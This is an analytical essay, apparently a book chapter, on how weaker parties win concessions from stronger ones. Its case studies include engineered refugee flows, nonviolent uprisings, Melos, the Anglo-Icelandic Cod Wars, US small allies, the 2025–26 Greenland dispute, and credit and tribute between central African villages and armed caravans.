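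Some threats fail because the strong side wants them to. In January 1991, George H. W. Bush's worst fear was that Saddam Hussein would leave Kuwait peacefully with his army intact. Haun argues that George W. Bush was also counting on Iraq to refuse American demands in 2002, since a refusal would help justify a war he had already decided on. A weaker party's leverage is of little use when its opponent doesn't want its demands met. Counting such cases also makes coercion look less effective than it is when the threatener wants a deal.

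### When the weaker side makes the demand

Weak states rarely use military threats to try to compel strong ones. Sechser counted 242 pairs of threatener and target, and a minor power threatened a major one in only 16 of them. Turkey made such threats in two crises, in 1922 and 1923, to try to make British, French and Italian forces leave territory it claimed. States that threatened targets with larger military budgets succeeded 60% of the time, but most of these cases were disputes between neighbours of the same rank, so the rate is weak evidence of how a small state would fare against a great power.

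Small states that want something from a great power usually look for pressure other than military force, as Iceland did when it threatened to leave NATO during its fishing disputes with Britain. In *Weapons of Mass Migration* (2010), the political scientist Kelly Greenhill studied a harsher method, which is to create a flow of refugees, or threaten to, in order to extract concessions. She found at least 56 attempts between 1951 and 2006. Those who tried it got at least part of what they wanted in 73% of the cases and nearly everything in 57%. Most of them were much weaker than their targets.

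In August 1994 Fidel Castro announced that Cuba would no longer stop people from leaving by sea, and more than 30,000 set out for Florida on rafts and small boats. Within weeks the United States agreed to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year legally, and Cuba agreed to stop the boats. Cuba couldn't have harmed the United States with its army without suffering losses it was unwilling to accept, but it lost very little by letting people leave.

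Greenhill attributes the success rate to divisions inside the target country. Some citizens insist on taking the refugees in and others on keeping them out, so the government angers one group whatever it does. Democracies that have publicly promised to protect refugees are especially vulnerable, because they look hypocritical if they turn people away. The concessions are also often easy for a rich country to grant, since it may only have to provide money, visas or diplomatic recognition.

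The tactic can backfire. Slobodan Milošević's forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of Kosovo in 1999, and the sight of them strengthened NATO's determination to keep bombing Serbia. Selection biases Greenhill's success rates upward, since rulers who expected to be ignored or invaded had no reason to try. Some successful blackmail has probably stayed secret, which would bias the rates downward. The tactic gets its leverage from the suffering of people who are usually weaker than either government.

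### Uprisings

Citizens who try to bring down their own government face an opponent that controls the police, the army and the treasury. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

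Their explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people and that rulers depend on the cooperation of others. Most people can't or won't join a guerrilla band, but they can stay home from work or stand in a square. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members and the average violent one about 50,000. A large crowd includes relatives and neighbours of the people the ruler needs to run the ports, the ministries and the riot squads. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army mutinied against Ferdinand Marcos, and huge crowds stood between the mutineers and the troops he sent to crush them. Soldiers refused to fire on the crowds, and within days Marcos had fled. He still had tanks, but he depended on people to drive them, much as Emerson's account of power would suggest.

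The comparison doesn't prove that a violent movement would double its chances by putting down its guns. People often take up arms where peaceful protest has already failed or where the government shoots protesters on sight, and any campaign would do badly there. The data also leave out small movements, such as a peaceful one that the police broke up when it had 200 members. Campaigns that count as nonviolent have often included some rioting, too. Nonviolent campaigns still had an advantage after statistical adjustments for differences between regimes, but not everything that leads a movement to choose its methods could be measured. The advantage did not extend to secession, where none of the nonviolent campaigns and only 4 of the 41 violent ones succeeded.

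Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Activists adopted this "3.5% rule" as a target, and in 2020 Chenoweth published a paper with cautions about it. Most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%. The figure also comes from campaigns whose organisers weren't aiming for it, so a movement that draws that many people to one protest without building a lasting organisation can't count on the same result. People are also more likely to join when a government already looks about to fall, so some of the turnout may be a result of a campaign's success rather than a cause of it.

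Chenoweth also found two campaigns that passed the threshold but failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. British forces put down the revolt in Brunei to help the ruler. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did the same for Bahrain's ruler by sending forces, and Bahrain's own security services had recruited many of their men abroad. A ruler who can bring in outsiders to police the country depends much less on the population's loyalty, so the size of a campaign matters less.

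In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time in the 2010s. Violent campaigns also became less effective and still did worse than nonviolent ones, succeeding about 8% of the time in the 2010s. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s.

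Chenoweth suggests that recent movements have relied too much on street demonstrations, which are quick to organise online, and too little on strikes, which reduce a government's income. Organising online also makes it easier for the police to find the organisers. Governments have studied earlier uprisings as carefully as protesters have. Many have learned to avoid the public massacres that once turned soldiers against their commanders, and instead to divide a movement or wait for the protesters to tire.

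## Case histories of small states facing great powers

The statistical records show how often weaker states succeed, but rarely how they do it. Histories of single disputes, the most famous of which is about a weaker state's failure, can trace what each government did and how the other responded.

### Melos, 416 BC

Spartan settlers had founded Melos, and unlike the other islands it had refused to join the Athenian empire. Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers. Before attacking, the commanders sent envoys who offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally and paid tribute. Thucydides did not hear the talks, and nobody knows how closely his dialogue follows them, but the dialogue is still a thorough list of the arguments open to a side that cannot win by force.

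The Melians first appealed to justice, but the Athenian envoys would discuss only interests. The Melians then argued that fair dealing was in Athens's own interest, because if its empire ever fell, others would take revenge and follow the example it had set. The Athenians said they would take that risk. Eleven years later Athens lost its fleet to Sparta, and the historian Xenophon describes Athenians lying awake, afraid of suffering what they had done to the Melians. But Sparta spared the city. In any case, possible future punishment by others gave the envoys no reason to leave Melos in 416.

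The Melians offered to stay neutral. The Athenians replied that Melian friendship would do them more harm than Melian hostility, because their subjects would see it as a sign of weakness. Being weak hurt the Melians' case, since a sea power would look feeble if it let such a small island defy it.

The Melians argued that attacking them would alarm every other neutral state. The Athenians thought that neutrals on the mainland felt safe and would be slow to take precautions. They worried more about independent islanders and Athens's own resentful subjects, and expected the fall of Melos to frighten both. The Melians also trusted in fortune and the gods. The Athenians answered that hope ruins people who stake everything on it, and that gods and men alike rule wherever they can.

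The Melians expected Sparta to rescue them, out of kinship and to keep the trust of its other friends. The Athenians said that Spartans avoided danger and would hardly cross to an island while Athens controlled the sea. No Spartan help came. The Melians held out into the winter and twice captured part of the siege lines, but Athens sent reinforcements, someone inside betrayed the town, and it surrendered. The Athenians killed the men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and settled 500 colonists there.

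Nearly all of these arguments were predictions about what others would do. The Melians named nothing of importance that they could give Athens, withhold from it or do to it. Athens needed no supplies from them, and the most they could do was force it to spend some months on a siege. Their only possible protector could not safely reach them. Their refusal to submit was credible, but Athens could take the island without their consent.

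### Iceland and Britain, 1952–1976

Iceland had fewer than 250,000 people and no army when it challenged Britain over fisheries. Its exports were almost entirely fish, according to Carson's *The Anglo-Icelandic Fisheries Disputes 1948-1976* (1979). Icelanders had reason to fear for the supply, because the average yearly catch on their fishing banks fell from 298,000 tons in the early 1930s to 185,000 in the late 1930s, although more boats were fishing with better equipment.

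Iceland extended its fishing limit four times. *The Cod and the Cold War* (Guðmundsson, 2006) recounts how Britain resisted each time and then largely gave way.

| Dispute | Limit claimed | British response | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–56 | 4 miles | The fishing industry kept Icelandic fresh fish out of Britain | The embargo ended and the limit stayed |
| 1958–61 | 12 miles | The navy protected trawlers inside the limit | Britain accepted roughly what Iceland had offered in 1958 |
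| 1972–73 | 50 miles | Tugboats, then the navy | Britain could catch 130,000 tons of cod a year for two years, without its largest trawlers |
| 1975–76 | 200 miles | Tugboats, then the navy | Thirty British trawlers could stay for six months |

The outcome of the first dispute depended on Iceland's ability to sell its fish elsewhere. Iceland's new limit also closed its bays to foreign boats, which nearly doubled the protected area, and British trawler owners responded with the embargo. Iceland then sold salted cod to Italy and Portugal and more frozen fish to the United States. The embargo also pushed Iceland, a NATO member, to trade more with the alliance's main enemy, the Soviet Union. The two countries signed a long-term trade agreement in 1953, and the Soviet Union soon became one of Iceland's most important trading partners.

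In the summer of 1958, Iceland's prime minister and foreign minister threatened to leave NATO and expel the American forces from their base at Keflavik if the Royal Navy entered Iceland's new 12-mile fishing limit. The navy entered as soon as the limit took effect, but Iceland stayed in NATO and let the American forces remain. Most Icelandic leaders wanted to stay in NATO, so carrying out the threat would have hurt them too.

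A later Icelandic government used its weakness at home as leverage instead. In September 1960 the prime minister, Ólafur Thors, told his British counterpart, Harold Macmillan, that he agreed with him but could not give way, because the communists would take over if he did. This was partly true, since his government did not have the votes in parliament for the compromise being discussed. Once British negotiators understood this, they conceded. Two British ministers said openly that NATO's position in the North Atlantic mattered more than the trawler owners of the Humber, the estuary where much of the fleet was based.

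On 5 September 1972 the Icelandic coastguard first used a device it had designed to cut the steel wires that hold a trawler's net. A coastguard ship could now make a trawler's voyage worthless without sinking the trawler or hurting anyone. To stop this, the Royal Navy had to keep the trawlers together in small guarded areas, where they caught less. Like the defender in a weakest-link contest, the navy had to protect every target. At times the disputes of the 1970s tied up 20 to 30 frigates that were meant to face the Soviet fleet. Frigates and coastguard ships rammed each other repeatedly, and many frigates had to go into dock for repairs.

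Britain's terms got worse as its last fishing dispute with Iceland went on. In January 1976 the two prime ministers discussed a deal that would have let British boats catch 65,000 tons of fish a year for two years, but one of Iceland's governing parties rejected it. In February Iceland broke off diplomatic relations, and protesters blocked the roads to the Keflavik base. At a NATO meeting in Oslo in May, the United States finally pressed Britain to give in. The settlement ended almost 570 years of British fishing in Icelandic waters.

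### Why Iceland won

In 2016 the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson reviewed the explanations that historians and political scientists have offered for Iceland's victories in the Cod Wars. The main ones are unequal stakes, pressure from allies, domestic politics and changes in the law of the sea. Steinsson defines the winner as the side that ended up closest to the final offer it made before Iceland extended its fishing limit, so a compromise can still be a victory.

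Iceland had more at stake than Britain in all four disputes, which could help explain why it prevailed. Fish paid for nearly everything Iceland imported, while in Britain the issue mattered mainly to a few ports. British newspapers complained in 1976 that the operation cost far more than the fishing was worth, and it had leaked out that much of the catch had become cat food. But the Melians had even more at stake than the Icelanders and were still defeated. Iceland could also make fishing in its waters unprofitable, and Britain was not prepared to sink Icelandic ships or occupy Icelandic harbours over cod.

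The evidence for pressure from allies is mixed. Such pressure had little effect on the embargo of the 1950s. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) write in *The 1971–1973 Cod War* that NATO and the United States pressed Britain to concede in 1973. But according to Guðmundsson, the American government urged caution without putting pressure on either side, and ordered its ambassador to NATO, Donald Rumsfeld, to stay out of the dispute. NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, did persuade Britain to withdraw its frigates that autumn, on condition that Icelandic leaders came to London for talks. The United States did apply pressure in 1976, but late in the dispute.

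In February 1976 British leaders told the West German chancellor that his government and other allies overrated Iceland's importance. Iceland's threat to leave NATO became more believable as its government seemed to be losing control of public opinion, and in May about 10,000 people demonstrated in Reykjavik against the NATO base. But the threat had less Soviet support than many in the West feared. Also in May, the Soviet ambassador told an Icelandic diplomat that an agreement with Britain would be in everybody's interest. The diplomat guessed that Moscow did not want members of its own alliance to think of leaving too.

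Domestic politics helps explain why the disputes started and lasted so long. No Icelandic government could give way and expect to survive. In Britain, trawler owners had great influence in the Conservative Party, as unions did in the Labour Party. Anthony Crosland, who became foreign secretary during the last dispute, represented the fishing port of Grimsby in parliament. However, Steinsson cites an earlier scholar, Hart, who thought domestic politics was not a major factor in British decisions. British officials also mistook Icelandic quarrels over tactics for doubts about the limit itself, which gave them a reason to wait for Iceland to give in.

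The changing law of the sea best explains why the final settlement was so one-sided. By 1976 it was clear that a UN conference would accept 200-mile limits as a general rule, and Britain expected to claim one itself. Britain would soon have lost its right to fish in Icelandic waters anyway. By Dahl's subtraction, Iceland's influence in the last dispute was to end British fishing there some years early, which may still have made a large difference to cod stocks. The explanation works less well for the earlier disputes, when the law was unsettled. In July 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled in Britain's favour on the 50-mile limit, but Iceland did not accept the court's jurisdiction.

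These explanations are compatible. Stakes and domestic politics made Iceland willing to persist, the net cutters and harsh conditions at sea made it hard for Britain to persist, and allies and the law affected when Britain stopped. The four disputes are not independent tests, because in the later ones Iceland's government knew that Britain had backed down before.

### Small allies of the United States

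Iceland's base gave it some influence over Britain through the Americans. Small allies could also influence the Americans themselves. In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that American leaders had persuaded themselves that every alliance mattered in the struggle with communism, so even an ally they could have done without could ask a lot of them.

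Keohane described three ways a small ally could influence the United States. It could bargain government to government, for example by offering a base in return for aid. It could work with a part of the American government that had its own reasons to help, such as an armed service that wanted the base. Or it could appeal to sympathetic groups among the American public. All three depend on the United States being a large, open and divided country. A small ally could find people in Washington to argue its case, while the Melians had no chance to find such supporters in Athens.

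#### South Korea

South Korea is a favourite example of the "tyranny of the weak". In June 1953 the United States was close to an armistice in the Korean War. President Syngman Rhee wanted to fight on and unify the country, and he suddenly released more than 25,000 anti-communist prisoners whose fate was still under negotiation. The armistice came anyway in July. South Korea also received a defence treaty, a large aid programme and a bigger army, though Rhee's defiance may not have been the reason.

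The order of events counts against that conclusion. *Gratuity or Tyranny* (1973) traces all three rewards to decisions and proposals that Americans made in April 1953, two months before Rhee released the prisoners. That month President Eisenhower commissioned the study that led to a billion dollars of aid, and his administration authorised the larger army. Two American generals were the first to suggest the treaty.

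The generals may have suggested it partly because they expected Rhee to make trouble over an armistice, in which case he had some influence before he did anything. But his unreliability had also hurt him. Before the war he had often threatened to march north, and American officials kept his army small for fear that he would. The US Senate approved the treaty on the understanding that it applied only to an attack from outside, so Rhee could not start a war and count on American help.

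*The Influence of Small States upon the Superpowers* (1975) compares five methods that South Korea used to influence Washington between 1950 and 1953. Moral appeals worked best, and public calls for help and for cooperation against the common enemy also worked. Refusing to cooperate and making proposals to gain a bargaining advantage worked least. Moral appeals don't work on every great power, and Athens rejected those of the Melians. But Rhee was appealing to a principle that the Americans had already adopted, and that helped them in their argument with the communists. Eisenhower had said in public that sending prisoners back against their will would "violate every moral standard by which America lives".

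#### Pakistan

*The Leverage Paradox*, Hathaway's study of relations between Pakistan and the United States, argues that Pakistan used its weaknesses as well as its assets to resist American pressure and to use American power for its own ends. Its main asset was its location. After an American-led air strike killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011, Pakistan closed its roads to NATO supplies for Afghanistan. The United States switched to longer northern routes, which cost it about $100 million more a month. The roads reopened in July 2012, after the American secretary of state said she was sorry.

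The argument from weakness is that Pakistan might collapse if Washington pushed too hard or cut off aid, and that extremists might then get its nuclear weapons. Schelling had seen the same kind of leverage in governments too weak to look after themselves. Pakistan can make this argument without threatening anything, so the argument cannot look like blackmail, and few American officials wanted to find out whether it was true. The United States gave Pakistan more than $30 billion in aid and military payments in the fifteen years after 2001, although American officials accused it throughout of sheltering the Afghan Taliban.

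The argument also has drawbacks for the country that uses it. A government that receives aid because it is fragile has less reason to become stable, and its leverage depends on the patron's current worries. In 1990, the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme, which American officials had known about for years. Pakistan had not become any stronger or weaker, but the United States needed it less because Soviet troops had recently left Afghanistan.

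#### Whether the influence is worth the price

Keohane studied small allies from Washington's point of view. Fifty years later, in *Influencing the United States*, James took the allies' point of view and asked whether trying to influence Washington was worth it. He divides their methods into bargaining, lobbying and bonding (building close political and institutional ties), each of which has risks as well as benefits.

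South Korea gained influence with the United States by fighting beside it in Vietnam. From 1965 it sent troops in return for money and equipment. About 50,000 were there at the peak, and about 5,000 died in the war. In 1970 the Nixon administration told South Korea that it was withdrawing some American troops from the country and would not negotiate the decision. American officials discussed it with the South Korean president for seven months, but the troops still left. A patron can also rearrange its commitments when it sees how a small ally could exploit them. The United States moved its remaining soldiers back from the border, partly so that a border clash would not automatically draw it into a war.

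Denmark has even more reason to ask James's question. It sent soldiers to Afghanistan to support the United States, and 44 of them died. A later American president still demanded part of Denmark's territory.

### Greenland, 2025–26

Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. Before returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump said the United States needed to own and control the island for its security, and refused to rule out force. In January 2026 he threatened a 25% tax on imports from several European countries unless Denmark gave up Greenland.

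Denmark and Greenland refused to discuss a transfer of sovereignty, and others joined them in opposing the American threats. Denmark sent hundreds of soldiers to the island, and several NATO allies sent small contingents. These forces could not have defeated an American invasion, but they made it likely that an invasion would kill soldiers from several allied countries. European politicians suspended a planned trade agreement with the United States and discussed sanctions. In Nuuk, Greenland's capital, about 4,000 people protested, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the city's population. In the United States, leading members of both parties objected, and a poll found that 73% of Americans opposed an invasion and 8% supported one.

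On 21 January Trump ruled out force and, after talks with NATO's secretary general, dropped the tariff threat. He kept saying that American control would be better, but the three governments signed a defence agreement in September.

The *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* and the governments of Greenland and the United States reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand its existing base at Pituffik, open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and set up further ones, the details of which are subject to mutual agreement. If officials cannot agree within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The article on defence areas provides no further step if the ministers also disagree.

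The agreement has no end date and bars military installations by non-NATO countries, according to Großwald's *United States, Denmark and Greenland Sign the 1951 Defence Agreement's Amendment* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump's Greenland Deal to Take Effect* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, reports that the United States also gains a say over sensitive foreign investments.

Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. *Greenland Parliament Ratifies Security Deal Agreed With Trump* (Rasmussen and Jacobsen, 2026) reports that the leading pro-independence party complained that Greenland had gained nothing economically. The Danish parliament followed on 19 November with a vote of 109 to 0. Only a formality remained after that, since the agreement takes effect when Denmark and Greenland send the United States a diplomatic note confirming that their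 parliaments have consented (Inquisitr, *Denmark's parliament backs US-Greenland security pact 109-0*, 2026).

The smaller side won if the outcome is judged against Trump's demand for Greenland, which he did not get. But compared with 2024, the United States has gained bases and influence over Greenland's affairs, while Denmark has gained mainly a promise to respect what it already had. The United States had also recognised Danish sovereignty over Greenland in 1916, 1941 and 1951, and none of those promises prevented the crisis. The new one may be more reliable, because the US government has now seen how Europe and Congress react. CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (2026) reports that Trump announced the deal gave his country "permanent control over security, and all other needs". Wording that lets both sides claim victory can make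 a deal possible, but it can also lead to disputes later.

It is just as hard to say what the American threats achieved. The United States once kept about 10,000 military personnel in Greenland under the 1951 treaty, and later itself cut the number to about 150. It could probably have had more bases by asking. If Trump demanded the whole island only to get better terms on bases, Denmark's success in keeping it is less impressive than it looks. Several kinds of pressure on Trump coincided within a few days in January, and nobody outside the White House can say which changed his mind.

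### Comparing the cases

The table rates each case on the three conditions that Long thinks a small state should check before trying to change a great power's policy. The ratings are rough judgements.

| What the weaker side wanted | Distance from the stronger side's policy | Importance to the stronger side's leaders | Were those leaders united? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melos: independence | Large | Moderate | Apparently | Destruction |
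| Iceland: wider fishing limits | Large | Low outside the fishing ports | No | Success |
| South Korea: no armistice | Large | High | Largely | Failure |
| South Korea: aid and a defence treaty | Small | High | Largely | Success |
| Pakistan: aid without changing its own policies | Large | High during the Afghan wars | No | Success while the wars lasted |
| Denmark: keeping Greenland | Large | High for the president, lower for most others | No | Sovereignty kept, bases conceded |

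The two South Korean rows are the most useful because both involve President Rhee dealing with the United States in the same year. He got what the Americans were already inclined to give, but not what they were determined to refuse. Judging from the other rows, a weaker state can succeed despite a large gap in power if the stronger side is divided. High importance can help or hurt the weaker side, since it made the Americans generous when they and Rhee wanted the same thing and immovable when they did not.

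*Small States, Great Power?* (Long 2017) also distinguishes three sources of a small state's power: its own assets, such as a good location or a scarce commodity; influence through its relationship with a great power; and joint action with other small states. Iceland used all three: its fishing grounds and position in the North Atlantic, American pressure on Britain, and the many coastal states that wanted wide fishing limits. Denmark had Greenland's location, which was also the reason for the American demand, and otherwise relied on the European Union and its NATO allies. Pakistan, which relied mostly on its own location and fragility, had little to fall back on when American interest faded, and the Melians had none of the three sources.

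### Courts, councils and conferences

Small states are the majority in most international organisations, but some are far more useful to them than others. In 1973 Iceland considered taking its complaint about the Royal Navy to the UN Security Council. The council's chairman told the Icelandic delegation that the council could do little more than ask both sides for restraint. The Norwegian ambassador warned that a vote would force the United States and France to side with Britain. Britain, as a permanent member, could also veto any resolution. NATO was not much more useful to Iceland, because it acts only by unanimous agreement and Britain was a member.

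At the UN conferences on the law of the sea, every country had a vote, and many poorer coastal states wanted what Iceland wanted. The conferences moved slowly, but they changed what counted as a normal fishing limit, and by 1976 Britain was defending a rule it was about to abandon. A weaker party therefore has reason to take its case to a forum where many others share its interest and the stronger party has no veto.

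Winning in an international court or negotiation may not change what the stronger party does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Small island states helped get the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C into the Paris climate agreement of 2015, but only the large emitters can meet it. Law helped Iceland as much as it did because Iceland's coastguard could enforce some of it.

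### Learning from famous successes

Researchers can use a detailed history to test causal claims in ways that a table of outcomes doesn't allow. Dates can rule out a cause. For example, the United States was already planning aid to South Korea before the defiance that supposedly won it. Records of private discussions can show the reasons decision-makers gave when they had no public audience.

Even good records can leave it unclear whether a threat worked. In July 1960 the British cabinet decided to send the navy back into Icelandic waters on 12 August unless talks had begun, and Iceland agreed to talks at the last minute. Guðmundsson found no document showing that the Icelandic government knew about the deadline. If it didn't, the timing was a coincidence rather than the result of a British threat.

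A single case history also can't show how common its outcome is, and writers tend to choose striking cases. Suppose 50 small states defy a great power and 5 succeed. Someone who studies only those five might find that all of them were stubborn and all had a military base that the great power wanted. They would have to study the 45 failures to tell which factor mattered. If those 45 states were just as stubborn, stubbornness does not explain the successes. If only 5 of them had such a base, then half of the states with a base succeeded and none of those without one did, so the base looks important.

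Long's book reduces this problem by pairing successes with failures in similar circumstances. He compares Bhutan with Nepal, which both lie between India and China; Malaysia with Myanmar, which both dealt with China over its Belt and Road investments; El Salvador with Honduras, which both host American bases; and Portugal with Greece in the euro crisis. The pairs can suggest which differences mattered, although two countries always differ in more than one way. A great power's divisions, or its lack of interest in an issue, are also easier to see once the small state has won. A government using Long's conditions has to judge them beforehand, as British ministers tried to do when they concluded that the Icelanders were split.

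## A case of trade without protection: central African villages and armed caravans

In the late nineteenth century, many villages in west central Africa had nobody to turn to when a caravan of armed traders arrived, whereas Iceland could look to its allies and Denmark to the rest of Europe. In *Trading with Bandits*, Leeson (2007) argues that the caravans bought goods they could have stolen because the villagers found ways to make robbery less profitable than trade.

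The villages lay around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers, far inland from the Angolan coast. Villagers gathered ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. The caravans carried these to European exporters and brought back cloth, beads, tobacco, gin and guns. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 members, often including slaves who carried the loads, and the largest had thousands. Portuguese governors ruled the coast and each chief ruled his own people, but no government had authority over dealings between a village and a passing caravan.

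Caravans usually had the advantage because they were the villagers' only source of guns. They could also choose a poorly defended village, attack without warning and leave for the coast before anyone organised a pursuit.

Merchants often keep each other honest by refusing to deal again with a cheat. A caravan had little to fear from a boycott, since it could take whatever the villagers refused to sell. The villagers also couldn't easily put more into fighting, as the poorer side does in Hirshleifer's contests, because they would have had to buy guns from the people they feared.

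### Keeping little in store

The villagers did control how much they produced. Leeson models this as a game in which they first decide whether to build up a large stock of goods or produce only enough to live on. The caravan then plunders, trades or stays away. The numbers in the table are illustrative, but they keep the order of his payoffs. The caravan's payoff comes first, with the village's in brackets.

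| The village's choice | Caravan plunders | Caravan trades | Caravan stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large stock | 100 (−60) | 80 (100) | 50 (60) |
| Small stock, trade on the spot | 20 (−40) | 10 (50) | 50 (40) |
| Small stock, trade on credit | 20 (−40) | 80 × d (100) | 50 (40) |

If the village has a large stock, the caravan does best by plundering it, and the villagers lose 60. If the stock is small, neither robbery nor trade on the spot is worth the journey, so the caravan stays away. The villagers can foresee this, so without credit they keep a small stock and get 40, though trade would have brought them 100.

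### Selling what does not exist yet

Credit let the villagers trade without keeping a stock. A trader handed over cloth, tobacco and gin, and the villagers promised to gather ivory or wax for him later. He could not steal tusks still on the elephants or wax still in the hives. He also had trouble taking back the goods he had advanced, because the villagers soon smoked the tobacco and drank the gin.

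The last row of the table shows the effect. Trade on credit is worth 80 to the caravan, but only when the villagers pay later. If d again stands for patience, here over the whole wait, trade is worth 80d today. That is more than the 50 from staying away if d is above 0.625. Plunder still brings only 20. A caravan with a d of 0.9 therefore ranks trade first (72), staying away second (50) and plunder last. If the village had held a large stock, the caravan would have ranked plunder first.

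This formula makes credit look a little too easy, because it treats the caravan's whole gain as coming later, although the trader hands over his cloth at once. Suppose the gain of 80 is ivory worth 130, minus 50 for the cloth and the journey. Trade on credit is then worth 130d − 50, and d has to be above 0.77. A trader who values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's would wait two years for his ivory but not three.

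The German traveller Paul Pogge reported that traders who had paid in advance for rubber, wax or tusks did wait "months and years" for delivery. Slow repayment kept the village's stocks low and gave the trader a lasting interest in its people. As Leeson (2005) points out in *Self-enforcing arrangements in African political economy*, he had to come back for each instalment and behave peaceably when he did. He also needed the villagers alive to gather what they owed him. Without the debt, a caravan could behave much like Olson's roving bandit. The debt gave it some of the stationary bandit's restraint without making it the village's ruler.

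A trader who was owed wax also had reason to stop other caravans from robbing his debtors, but there is little evidence that traders did so. In Leeson's example, chiefs and traders from Bihé, in the Angolan highlands, felt cheated in business and had three caravans from another region plundered. They were avenging their own losses, and the account of the quarrel does not mention any village that they protected.

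The villagers also needed a reason to repay. Credit could make violence less likely at the first meeting, but repayment could still depend on the threat of violence at the second. In the model, a caravan that finds no goods waiting takes whatever it can, so villagers lose by defaulting. Having little to steal deterred robbers, but it should have worried lenders, who would have little to seize if a debt went unpaid. Some lenders solved this by seizing people. When one chief could not pay, a trader called Hassani took ten men and ten goats from him. According to *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions (2009)*, lenders in West Africa often held human pawns, people whom borrowers handed over as security.

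### Tribute

Some villages held much of their wealth in cattle and slaves, which they could not leave ungathered in the forest. Suppose raiding such a village brings a caravan 60 instead of 20. By the simpler formula, the caravan now does better by trading on credit only if d is above 0.75. A caravan with a d of 0.7 would therefore rob this village, though it would have traded with one that had nothing to steal.

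Leeson argues that these villages protected themselves by charging tribute to the caravans that came to trade, which offset their losses to the caravans that raided them. A caravan with a d of 0.9 gets 72 from trading and 60 from plunder, so it will pay up to 12 for the right to trade. If a village loses 40 in a raid and one caravan in four is a raider, the other three pay up to 36 in tribute, which covers most of the loss. If half of the caravans are raiders, the village collects at most 12 for each raid, less than a third of the loss.

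The form of the payments fits the theory fairly well. Chiefs often asked for things their people would use up quickly, such as an ox or alcohol, or for European novelties such as a watch, which no trader would bother to steal and carry back to the coast. In return, they gave food or shelter worth much less.

It is harder to see why a caravan would believe a chief who threatened not to trade. If he refused, the caravan could rob the village, leaving him worse off than if he had traded without tribute. A chief who received many caravans had more reason to stand firm, like the gang that collects from a whole street. Some chiefs also put pressure on caravans by keeping the only canoe on their own side of a river, and others could refuse to provide guides for the next stage of the journey.

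Tribute may therefore have been a toll that chiefs could enforce rather than insurance for the weak. Beatrix Heintze's chapter in *Angola on the Move* (Heintze and von Oppen, 2008) describes it as payment for safe lodging and reports that powerful courts sometimes held caravans until they met their hosts' demands. One of Leeson's own examples also fits this reading. He cites a missionary's remark, published in 1897, that the Luvale chief Kakenge taxed the traders who entered his country. Kakenge is a hereditary title, and *Reassessing the Significance of Firearms in Central Africa* (Macola, 2010) finds that traders already feared its holder in the 1850s. The Luvale had "many guns" by then and attacked passing caravans.

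### How much the evidence can carry

Leeson relies on detailed reports by about 20 European travellers, many of them traders and others explorers or missionaries. For the volume of trade, he uses a historian's estimate that producers in the remote interior supplied close to $4 million of legal exports a year through Angola by the end of the century. That estimate shows that a lot of trade took place, but nobody counted how often a caravan's visit ended in robbery.

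Trade also grew for other reasons. Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer, in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble*, find that African export prices rose sharply between 1835 and 1885. Industrial demand then set off a rubber boom. Higher prices could have drawn more caravans inland even if villagers had no new way to protect themselves.

The best evidence for the credit mechanism is its timing. Credit should do little to protect villagers from slavers, because a village cannot avoid having people to seize. Leeson finds few mentions of credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main export, and many in the second half, when ivory, wax and rubber replaced them. But most of the travellers he cites wrote in the second half, so mentions of almost anything would be more common then. Ball also traces the practice of lending to Portuguese and Luso-African traders back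 to the slave trade, and these traders may simply have passed the custom on to the villages. Pogge reports that collectors wanted payment first, but not that they feared robbery.

Macola describes travellers' accounts as often myopic and Eurocentric but indispensable for studying economic life. A trader who complained that he had to give credit presumably knew what he was owed. News of violence was less reliable. Heintze found that half a dozen Chokwe raiders could become an advancing army as the story was retold, and that the Imbangala, who controlled the main crossings of the Kwango River, spread frightening rumours to keep rivals out. Gordon (2023), in *Quotidian Politics of a Love Story*, shows that the interests of caravan societies even shaped a famous royal legend that a Portuguese explorer recorded. There is also a selection effect, because travellers could describe the business habits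 only of villages that were still there.

### Violence, and what the villagers gained

Armed traders went on enslaving people throughout the period. In *Across Africa*, his account of crossing the continent in the 1870s, Cameron describes travelling with the caravan of a slave trader named Alvez. One chapter summary lists "No Mercy for the Weak" and "Cringing to the Strong" among the habits of Alvez's people, and another records that the slave trade was increasing. Heintze also reports more slave raids in the second half of the century. Leeson accepts that credit gave little protection against traders who wanted slaves, so his mechanism covers only part of what a caravan might want.

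Some communities in the region were themselves well armed and took part in the slave trade. Guns were still rare among the Kololo of the upper Zambezi in the 1850s, but the Luvale and Chokwe had plenty, and the Luvale were among Angola's main suppliers of slaves. Ball describes the Ovimbundu, the highland people who ran many of the caravans, as both victims and perpetrators of the slave trade. A community strong enough to make caravans trade with it might therefore have raided weaker neighbours for the captives it sold.

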